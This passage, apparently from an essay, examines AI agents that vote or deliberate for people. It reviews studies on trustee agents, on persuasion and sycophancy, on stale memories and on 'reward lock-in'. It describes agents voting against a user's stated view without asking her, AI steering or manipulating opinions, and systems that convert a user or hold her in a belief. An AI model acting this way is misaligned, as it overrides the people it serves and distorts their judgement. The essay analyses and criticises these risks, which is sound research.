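Earp and colleagues want a P4 to predict which treatment fits a patient's deeper values, rather than what she would actually say, because she might refuse an injection only out of a morbid fear of needles. Someone else then has to decide which of her reactions are mere fears, which may be unavoidable if she is unconscious. Maria's support for the ban may also come from fear, after one terrible news story, but she can decide for herself whether to trust that fear.

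The main difference between the two cases is whether the person can be consulted. The patient can't answer, so defenders of the proposal compare it with the guesses of stressed relatives. Dworkin makes an exception for an unconscious patient who would have agreed to a transfusion, on the grounds that the patient "has lost nothing by not being consulted". Maria is a competent adult, and her agent can reach her by phone. If it votes no without telling her, she loses the chance to stop it.

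An agent that acted on Maria's considered view would be replacing a decision she has already made, whereas the surrogate decides for a patient who hasn't made one. That difference remains even if, as a supporter of considered views could object, Maria would need a weekend to find out her considered view and so can't report it on request any more than the patient can report his wishes.

The comparison with substituted judgement works better if a ballot closes tonight, Maria has never mentioned the issue and she isn't answering her phone. Even then, it mostly supports predicting what she would say if the agent reached her. A surrogate using substituted judgement considers what the patient would choose if she had her ordinary capacity to choose, and Maria already has that capacity without a weekend of briefings.

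### Voting for someone's welfare

The study by Fulay and colleagues shows what can happen when an agent stops following what people say. The researchers used five delegate prompts and six trustee prompts. In the trustee prompts, they asked how much a person would gain or lose from each result, but never what the person would think after deliberating.

Besides the discounting formula with six five-year periods, the researchers used a simpler one with only two scores for each possible vote:

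total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score.

One of the hundred invented voters is a Republican who believes in fiscal restraint and looks after her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude scored a yes vote at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote at 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. If α is 1, only the short term counts, and the trustee votes no by 75 to 55. If α is 0, only the long term counts, and it votes yes by 70 to 50. The two votes tie at 62.5 when α is 0.5.

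α therefore has opposite meanings in the two formulas. With the six periods, an α of 1 gives the distant future full weight, and here it gives the long term none. The paper averages the results of both methods and plots them against a single α, which makes sense only if the researchers reversed one of the scales. It doesn't explain whether they did.

The table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's default. The trustee figures weight the long term heavily.

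| | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

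Averaged across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% of delegate votes to 92% of trustee votes. For Claude Sonnet alone, the figures were 59% and 77%. Republican and poorer voters shifted most. If people used such agents in a real election, the agents would change conservatives' votes far more often than liberals', and in a liberal direction.

The trustees did better where experts largely agree. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' default views also matched the experts' on these subjects, so the votes may reflect the experts' reasons or just those defaults.

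Some results were erratic. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, but it voted that way less often as a trustee than as a delegate. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of about 97% of the voters, but when the question was reversed, it voted to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak to score people's welfare reliably. Newer models may be more consistent than these four.

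The shift towards the default may not all be bias. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it voted for the pension because she needs the money. That seems a fair judgement of her finances, but it isn't a prediction of her considered view, because she could spend a weekend learning exactly how much the pension would pay her and still vote no on principle.

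In a conference paper published in March 2026, Fulay and colleagues conclude that any deference to an agent's judgement should be explicit to the user. They also warn that if many people relied on trustees, the companies that supply the models could gain a great deal of power over decisions.

### Choosing how to be represented

If Maria has told her agent to vote on the view it predicts she would reach, the agent is carrying out her choice, and she has actually consented. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that patients could similarly state in an advance directive whether they wanted a relative or a statistical predictor to decide for them. Earp and colleagues describe a proposal in which a P4 would fill in the directive and the person would approve or edit it while still able to.

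An instruction like this can conflict with what Maria says later. Suppose she gave it in January, and in June the agent tells her it is about to vote no, and she objects. Both the instruction and the objection are decisions she actually made.

Philosophers discuss a related conflict in dementia. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) describes Ms Bell, who has dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she used to want to keep in the family. Some philosophers would consult her former values only once she could no longer value or care about anything. Franklin-Hall thinks a former value can count sooner, if she can no longer understand and reconsider it. He is writing about what is good for her and leaves sovereignty aside. Maria can still understand why she gave the January instruction and has changed her mind, so on either account her June view should prevail.

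Maria might want an instruction that is harder to withdraw, because she knows that she gets carried away by the news. But if the agent could ignore her objection whenever it thought she was carried away, it would again be judging which of her views were real. It would be safer for Maria to ask that any objection take effect only if she repeats it the next morning, as long as that is before the ballot closes. Lafont's demand for continuing control over decisions also counts against any instruction that Maria can't take back.

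Most people will probably never choose a rule, so whoever sets the default will choose for them. Ticking one box in a long list of terms and conditions wouldn't be much better than hypothetical consent. The current view is the better default because people can easily see when an agent has got their current view wrong. The group also has a stake in the choice, and a tenants' committee might reasonably insist that every vote express what a tenant actually thinks, even if some tenants would be happy to send predictions of what they would think after deliberation.

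An agent can also follow a person's current view and tell them if it expects that view to change with deliberation. It could tell Maria that it will vote yes as she asked, but that it sees a 70% chance she would vote no after studying the bill, mainly because of the identity documents. She could then keep her vote, change it or read more. Low and colleagues let Habermolt's users correct their agents afterwards. With a single ballot that may be too late, so the agent should tell Maria before it votes. It should also say how often its past estimates were right, since 70% alone may sound more reliable than it is.

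### When to ask for a person's time

If the agent disclosed every possible gap, Maria would soon stop reading. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to decide which questions to ask. The agent estimates how much the user's answer would improve its final action, on average, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden on the user. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

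A simple version for Maria uses three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that her current and considered views differ, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong one, and *c* the cost of her time. The agent asks her to deliberate if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose she would give up ten hours of her time to avoid casting the wrong vote, and studying the ban would take two. If the chance that her views differ is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours, which is more than two, so the agent asks her. If the chance is 0.1, the expected loss is one hour, and the agent votes as she says without asking her.

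*L* has to measure how much Maria cares about casting a vote she would stand by, and only she can say how much that is. If *L* measured her vote's effect on the result instead, the agent would never ask, because one ballot almost never decides anything.

The agent can lower *c* by asking for less. A one-minute question about identity documents could be worthwhile even when a weekend isn't, though it would uncover fewer changes of mind. The agent can also search what Maria has already told it before asking her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either keep searching for an answer or ask a human. In its example, the agent asks immediately when asking places little burden on the human, and only after six failed searches when the burden is very high.

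The rule would give people with free time a further advantage. If giving up two hours is as hard for the night-shift worker as giving up four is for Maria, the worker's agent won't ask at *p* = 0.3, because three is less than four.

The calculation also assumes that the agent will follow Maria's current view if it doesn't ask. Dong and colleagues' method has no such restriction. An agent using it takes whichever action has the best expected result, so without asking it would vote on whichever view was more likely to be her considered one. With *L* = 10 and *c* = 2, this gives:

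| Chance that the views differ | Expected loss from voting as Maria says | Expected loss from the likelier vote | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Votes as she says |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | Asks her to deliberate |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | Votes against what she says, without asking |

Once the agent is confident that Maria would change her mind, this method gives it no reason to consult her. Developers who use the method would have to add a ban on overriding her, because the calculation doesn't include one.

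Defenders of current views reject how this calculation measures loss. It treats a vote as wrong whenever the vote differs from what Maria would conclude after deliberating. If she says yes and the agent votes yes, the calculation may record a loss of ten, though the agent did what she asked. Defenders of current views would set that loss at zero, so *p* × *L* is zero however likely she is to change her mind. They see a loss when the agent votes against her current view, even if it correctly predicts what she would conclude, while the calculation treats that vote as a success.

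Adding a penalty for overriding Maria wouldn't satisfy them. The agent would still override her if *L* were large enough, so she wouldn't have the last say.

They could still accept the rule as a guide to when the agent should interrupt Maria, provided that she sets *L* herself and can switch the requests off. The agent would then use its prediction only to decide whether to send her a message. If she ignores the message, the agent votes for the ban.

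## Does an AI that helps people deliberate also steer them?

Suppose Maria answers the message and spends two hours discussing the social media ban with her agent. The agent chooses which facts to give her and which objections to raise, and by the end she opposes the ban. If a different model would have left her supporting it, her considered view is partly a product of the model. She could catch an agent voting against her stated view by comparing the vote with that view, but the comparison wouldn't reveal this kind of influence, which changes the view itself.

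### Persuasion and manipulation

Helping people deliberate inevitably influences them, and would be of little use if it didn't. An agent persuades a person when it gives her reasons she can assess for herself, and manipulates her when it changes her mind by deceiving her, hiding what someone is trying to achieve, or bypassing her judgement. If the agent tells Maria that the bill requires identity documents, she can look up the bill and decide how much that matters to her. If it invents a leak of such documents, or keeps mentioning her children because she agrees to more when she is worried, it is manipulating her.

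*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists three worries about the political influence of language models. They could favour one side, lead people away from the truth, or undermine people's autonomy by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. Only the third is clearly manipulation. An agent could give a million people only true and relevant reasons and still tip a vote by choosing more of them from one side. Each person could assess the reasons she received, but not the ones the agent left out.

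Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, write that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. If a model leans one way by accident of its training, there is no purpose to conceal. The model can still steer Maria without anyone manipulating her, so a rule against manipulation wouldn't protect her.

### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

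To judge whether a model's influence is good, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on which policies they favour. Hewitt and colleagues used the deliberative poll, in which people read vetted briefings and talk in mixed groups. They argue that if talking to an AI moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is benign.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine came from America in One Room events and dealt with taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The other 36 came from Meta's 2023 forum and dealt with chatbots. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six AI models and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4.

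The researchers asked three-quarters of the participants to discuss their topic and explore their own views. The rest, a control group, talked to the same models about travel. The researchers never told the models to persuade anyone. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the 0 to 10 scale for questions on US politics and 1.30 points for questions on chatbots. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The two averages count movement in either direction and don't subtract movement in the control group, so they include the normal variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice.

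Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the AI conversations too. The association was statistically significant for proposals about both US politics (*p* = 0.02) and chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The people who had talked about travel showed no significant association (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26), so using a chatbot or answering twice doesn't by itself explain the result.

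The effect on party divisions was different. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The overall spread of opinion (the standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. That rise was not clearly different from the change among the controls (*p* = 0.07).

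### The same average from a different process

Two processes can shift a group's average opinion by the same amount but change its members' views differently. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a proposal, the Democrats at 8 and the Republicans at 4. In a deliberative poll, the Democrats hear Republicans' objections and drop to 7, while the Republicans stay at 4. If they talk to an AI instead, the Democrats drop to 7.5 and the Republicans to 3.5. The average falls from 6 to 5.5 in both cases, but the gap between the parties narrows only in the deliberative poll.

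| Invented figures | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| After a deliberative poll | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| After talking to an AI | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

The benchmark's main comparison would treat these two results as the same. A model that lectured everyone in favour of whichever side the poll's participants ended up supporting would also score well. Because different people took part in the polls and the AI conversations, the comparison can't show whether the AI changed the minds of the people who would have changed theirs through deliberation.

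Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the party gap persisted because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They didn't test this, but other research makes it plausible. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models shift their answers towards a user's stated ideology. Replacing one contested term in a question with another, and changing nothing else, reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes ChatGPT and Grok tailoring political information to users who only hinted at their ideology over several turns.

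An agent with a long memory of Maria's opinions has many hints about what she thinks, and might steer her towards her own starting point instead of the model's. She would spend two hours on the ban, hear mostly reasons she already agreed with, and come away more confident in the same view. The party gap could also have arisen simply because participants talked alone with an AI and never met anyone from the other party.

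Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. A model could match the poll results through a process quite unlike deliberation. A conversation with the model might also sometimes inform people better than the poll did, and training would then penalise the better influence. If a poll had found that people move one point against the social media ban, a model trained to reproduce that result would learn to move Maria one point against it by whatever means worked. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much in a few years.

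### What makes an AI persuasive

Much larger experiments have tested models told to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked to models that argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, which suggests that an agent's knowledge of its user may add little to its ability to persuade them.

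However, the information was often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims rather than what persuaded people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The models shifted people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation. People's ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation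 of 0.05).

This makes it harder to tell persuasion from manipulation. Maria could assess any one of those claims given time, but nobody can assess 37 in 15 minutes. An agent that overwhelms her with facts may bypass her judgement as effectively as one that plays on her fears.

### Influence without instructions to persuade

Maria's agent would be trying to help her, so studies in which nobody told the AI to change minds are more relevant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read summaries that GPT-4o had written without any political instruction. The AI summaries were factually accurate, but their readers gave slightly more liberal answers on related issues,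 such as whether strikes are appropriate, than Wikipedia's readers did. The difference was 0.1 points on a five-point scale, or 0.14 standard deviations.

That effect is small for one reader, but a slant shared by every copy of a model doesn't cancel out across a population as individual mistakes do. If opinions followed a bell curve and were evenly split, moving everybody 0.14 standard deviations toward support would raise it from 50% to about 56%. This figure is tentative. The researchers asked for opinions right after the reading, so they don't know how long the effect lasts. And when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no clear effect on any group.

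AI that helps people write can also shift their views. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. They moved towards its position even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the suggestions could influence even people who ignored them. This is a problem for an agent that drafts an opinion in Maria's name and then asks her whether it sounds right, because reading the draft may change her view.

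The most reassuring result comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

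An agent that helps people deliberate can't force them either, but it does invite them to discuss a policy at length. In that respect, Maria's two hours would resemble the single conversation more than the eight weeks of everyday use, although her agent would have no instruction to persuade her.

Even strong persuasion fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Policy views in Dallas had also moved much of the way back after ten months, so we can't use fading to tell steering from honest deliberation. Fading also gives little protection if voting ends the next morning.

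### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The agent could show Maria the opposing case. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) tested a version of this on 83 people. Of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. An agent that argued only against Maria's current view might therefore steer her more than one that gave her both sides. But each group had fewer than 30 people, and these percentages don't show whether anyone changed their opinion for a good reason.

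Maria could also consult several models and see where they disagree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) sets out a research agenda for plural chatbots of this kind, but their effect on deliberation is still largely untested. Several models may offer less variety than their number suggests. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested moved opinions in much the same way, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire. If three models share a lean, Maria may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

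Human discussion looks more promising because other people bring reasons that no model selected, but the evidence for it is indirect. The party gap narrowed in the polls and not in the AI conversations, but the polls also had expert panels, lasted far longer and took place in different years. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that AI conversations can also narrow divisions when they are designed to defy what people expect of each party, though most of the effects did not last.

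A direct test would randomly assign people to be briefed by one of two AI helpers with opposite leanings. Half of each group would then discuss the issue with people who had used the other helper. Among people who had no discussion, the difference between the two groups' final views would measure how far the helpers steer people. If the difference was smaller among those who did, human discussion would have corrected some of the steering.

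Some evidence supports another safeguard, slowing the agent down. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, but people also felt they had learned less. These models were trying to persuade, and the limit may matter less for a helper that isn't. Short messages would still give Maria time to check one claim before the next arrived.

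Auditors can look for a political slant that no single user would notice. In CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions just before the midterms, twice with its memory of them on and twice with it off. Two AI judges scored each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). This method can detect slanted answers, but it doesn't measure whether they change anyone's mind.

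To audit changes of mind, researchers need a control group and a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*².

Detecting a shift of 0.14 requires about 800 people per group, and detecting one of 0.034 requires about 13,600. Also asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces these numbers. Maria can't run such a test on herself, so she depends on developers or outside researchers. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that auditors should worry most about shifts that benefit the company behind the model, such as growing support for letting chatbots use people's data. Their experiment shows that such an audit is feasible, but it doesn't show that publishing the results would reduce steering.

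Researchers have tested disclosure more thoroughly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no notice and by 13.1 points when a label said the content was AI-generated, which nearly all of them already knew. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Short warnings also reduced persuasion across two experiments with 3,208 people, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

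Warnings about bias can also make people less receptive to good information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with economists' consensus on some policy. ChatGPT argued for the consensus, and it persuaded people less if they had read that it was biased against their party.

A helper that hasn't been told to persuade has no hidden position to reveal, but it could still tell Maria what an audit had found. For example, the audit might show that people who discuss the ban with this model end up, on average, half a point more opposed to it than people who read the official briefing. None of these experiments tested such a notice, but it would give her a reason to read the briefing too before she tells the agent how to vote.

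## Does an AI representative freeze people's views?

Suppose Maria reads the briefing, keeps her opinion and has her agent vote for the social media ban. Two years later a stricter ban comes up, and the agent votes for that too. Maria may have changed her mind by then, in which case the agent is voting on an opinion she no longer holds. Or she may still hold it because the agent dealt with the subject and she never had to think about it again.

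An AI representative could freeze views in four ways:

- The agent keeps using an old record of what Maria thinks.
- Maria misses the discussions her agent attends, so she never hears the reasons that would have changed her mind.
- People read what agents write, and new models learn from it, until everyone's opinions settle around the same positions.
- Maria gets out of practice at deliberating and finds it harder to reconsider anything.

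An old record misstates what Maria thinks. Missed discussions, feedback and lack of practice could affect her views themselves, and she wouldn't discover those effects by checking the record.

### How Habermolt handles a change of mind

Habermolt gives the best evidence on old records because its users can correct almost everything their agents do. The agents look for open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and write their opinions from memory, so a user may not know that a deliberation exists.

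The platform combines the agents' rankings of the candidate statements using the Schulze method, under which a statement that beats every other one head to head always wins. New statements can arrive at any time, even after many agents have ranked the old ones. Until an agent ranks a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of that agent's ranking. If Maria's agent had ranked four statements, a fifth would enter in third place, whatever she would think of it.

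The platform recalculates the winner whenever a user corrects something. To bring people back, it emails them weekly about one recent action by their agent. A language model picks the action by comparing what the agent did with the user's stored memory and estimating the risk of misrepresentation. This could catch an agent that misread its memory, but it is poorly suited to detecting frozen views, because a vote that follows a memory two years out of date will look faithful.

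Few people used these tools. Low and colleagues report that of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, 8 had ever revised one. They also report that 82% of opinions were never revised. If that percentage covers all 2,404 opinions on the platform, more than 400 were revised, an average of more than 50 for each of the eight users. That count may include updates that agents made by themselves.

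Even when a user corrects the agent's memory, the correction affects only what the agent says in future. The opinions it has already given in similar deliberations stay as they were. The user has to find and revise each one, so the more an agent has done for someone, the more work a correction takes.

The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting the agent's mistake or has changed their mind. If the agent misunderstood Maria, its earlier votes on related questions were probably wrong when it cast them. If she changed her mind, those votes were right at the time, and only decisions that are still open need attention. Low and colleagues suggest asking users, when they make a revision, which of the two happened.

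The few detailed corrections on record mostly concern errors. In 15 requests for a rewrite, users typically wanted the agent to tone down a claim, mention a second consideration or use simpler words. One request changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Habermolt's instructions may partly explain the overstatement, since they tell agents to open with a clear claim and not to hedge. The rewrites didn't always help. One user objected to a conclusion about world government because Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

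### What rare revision means

We can't tell from the revision rate why the 83 users never revised an opinion. They may have been satisfied, or indifferent because nothing depended on the result. Or their agents may have been misrepresenting them, and they would have objected if they had looked.

Low and Duys favour indifference as an explanation, writing that nobody bothers to check an agent if the outcome changes nothing. If they are right, Habermolt would be a poor guide to a binding vote on the ban, where Maria would have more reason to check her agent. To tell the explanations apart, the platform could show a random sample of these users what their agents had said and ask whether they agreed. Satisfied users would mostly say yes, neglectful ones would find mistakes, and indifferent ones might not answer even for a small payment.

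There is some indirect evidence against satisfaction. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is higher when the texts are closer in meaning. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions.

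This suggests the agents partly filled gaps with the model's default. If so, an unrevised agent might preserve an opinion Maria never held. Low and Duys warn that such an agent ends up reflecting the company that built its model. But the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, compared with 766 from memory. People who ask for an interview may also have more unusual opinions, or choose topics on which people differ more.

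### Memories that go out of date

Maria may change her mind without telling her agent. Suppose the agent has recorded that she wants the ban because her son sleeps badly. A year later she mentions that he has been ill and that an online group of other patients helps him cope. She says nothing about the ban, but a good agent would recognise that its record of her view may be out of date.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect such changes. In one of its 400 scenarios, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each model whether the old fact still held, asked for help in a way that assumed it did, and asked for help without mentioning it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall. When the new information contradicted the old fact fairly directly, Gemini detected the change in 92% of cases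 if asked about it, but in only 30% if the request assumed that nothing had changed.

An agent that writes Maria's opinion from her memory file is in a similar position to a model facing the second kind of request, because the task assumes the file is still correct. Finding the new information isn't enough, since one memory system retrieved it for 77.5% of those requests and still answered 99% of them wrongly.

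Chao and colleagues then built a system that labels each related memory as still valid, out of date or unknown whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. *HabitusMem* (2026) similarly stores beliefs about what a user's history implies now, instead of what the user said. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) also describes a memory that crosses out old food preferences, while a system that searches past conversations keeps retrieving them.

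These tests have right answers, since someone with a broken leg won't be cycling to work, but her son's illness doesn't settle what Maria thinks of the ban. She might still support it, perhaps with an exception for patient groups. The agent should mark her view as unknown and ask her, because inferring a new view and voting on it would only replace an old record with a guess.

### Serving someone whose preferences change

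An agent with an accurate record could still hold Maria in place if it influences what she thinks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of this. Let θ*ₜ* be a person's state of mind at time *t*, and let *R*_θ(*a*) be the score that someone in state of mind θ would give to the system's action *a*. In slightly simplified notation, a system that serves the person's initial preferences maximises

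*R*_θ₀(*a*₀) + *R*_θ₀(*a*₁) + *R*_θ₀(*a*₂) + …

and one that serves the preferences of each moment maximises

*R*_θ₀(*a*₀) + *R*_θ₁(*a*₁) + *R*_θ₂(*a*₂) + …

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He never wants to see them before this change, but always does afterward. Under the second formula, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so over three or more steps the system does best by converting him. Under the first formula, the system does best by not converting him if it learned his preferences before the change. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned them, it does best by keeping him one and drawing him back if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

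Asking Bob again may not release him, because by then he sincerely wants to stay as he is. The same could happen to Maria. If her agent has spent a year sending her mostly reasons for the ban, she will sincerely say she supports it when she is interviewed again.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. They find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Six of them translate easily to Maria's case:

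| Whose judgement the agent serves | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Maria as she was at the first interview | The agent keeps her there |
| Maria at each moment | The agent moves her towards views that are easier to satisfy |
| Maria at the end, looking back | Any influence succeeds if she comes to approve of it |
| Maria as she would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help her do better than that |
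| A Maria whose state of mind somebody has picked out as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every Maria she might become, all of whom must prefer the action to no action | The agent often does nothing |

These dangers depend on whether the agent can influence Maria and whether its training rewards the results. An agent that only reads a file and casts a ballot has little opportunity to influence her. But suppose developers train agents on how often users approve of the agents' votes. A user whose opinions never change is easier to represent, so the training could favour agents that keep opinions fixed, even if nobody intended it.

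### How a predicted considered view can freeze someone

An agent that predicts Maria's considered view can freeze her views, as can one tied to her current view. The predicting agent expects her to change her mind, but it fixes in advance where her thinking is supposed to end and serves that predicted view whatever she goes on to think. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in the fifth row of the table, and a predicted considered view belongs there too.

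Suppose the agent predicts in January that Maria would oppose the ban after deliberating, because adults would have to upload identity documents. In June, a new method lets phones confirm a person's age without documents. If the agent keeps its January prediction, it will vote against a ban that Maria would now support if she were informed. It could predict her view again, but it would still rely on the same interview and on evidence of how people changed their minds in earlier deliberations about other proposals.

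Suppose Maria spends a weekend studying the ban and still supports it. The agent could decide that her deliberation was incomplete and that a better briefing would have changed her mind. If it reasons that way every time, nothing she concludes can count against its prediction. And if the agent also chooses what she reads, it could make the prediction come true. To avoid both problems, the agent should replace its prediction with her actual conclusion, even when it thinks her deliberation fell short of its ideal.

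### Feedback between models and users

People learn from AI models, which are trained on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and tells the AI their estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and sends everyone the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements.

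Everyone treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report back with too much confidence, and the AI then counts that evidence again.

Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. When the AI passes on some confidence, each person takes in a share λ₂ of it, the AI takes back a share λ₁ of that, and this happens for all *N* − 1 people. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the recycled confidence by

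(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually prevail and everyone reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of an answer that depends heavily on its early errors. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the number is exactly 1. Raising both weights to 0.11 makes it 1.21.

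This may make lock-in look easier than it is. If the AI gives each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the number equals λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each report may fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and knowledge that models gain independently of people weaken the loop. The ban also isn't a number with a true value, though opinions on it could still converge for the same reason.

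AI representatives could strengthen the feedback loop between models and people's views. Suppose Maria's agent writes an opinion that is partly the model's default, and the group's statement draws on it. Maria reads the statement and comes to agree with it. The agent then records that position as her own view, and a later model may learn from it.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents' opinions came to cluster near one extreme. But GPT-4.1-Nano played all the agents and the authority. Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans ended up with much the same views whether or not they heard one another, so agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence about people.

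Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart they were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

Variety in concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. An analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for who they were, found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

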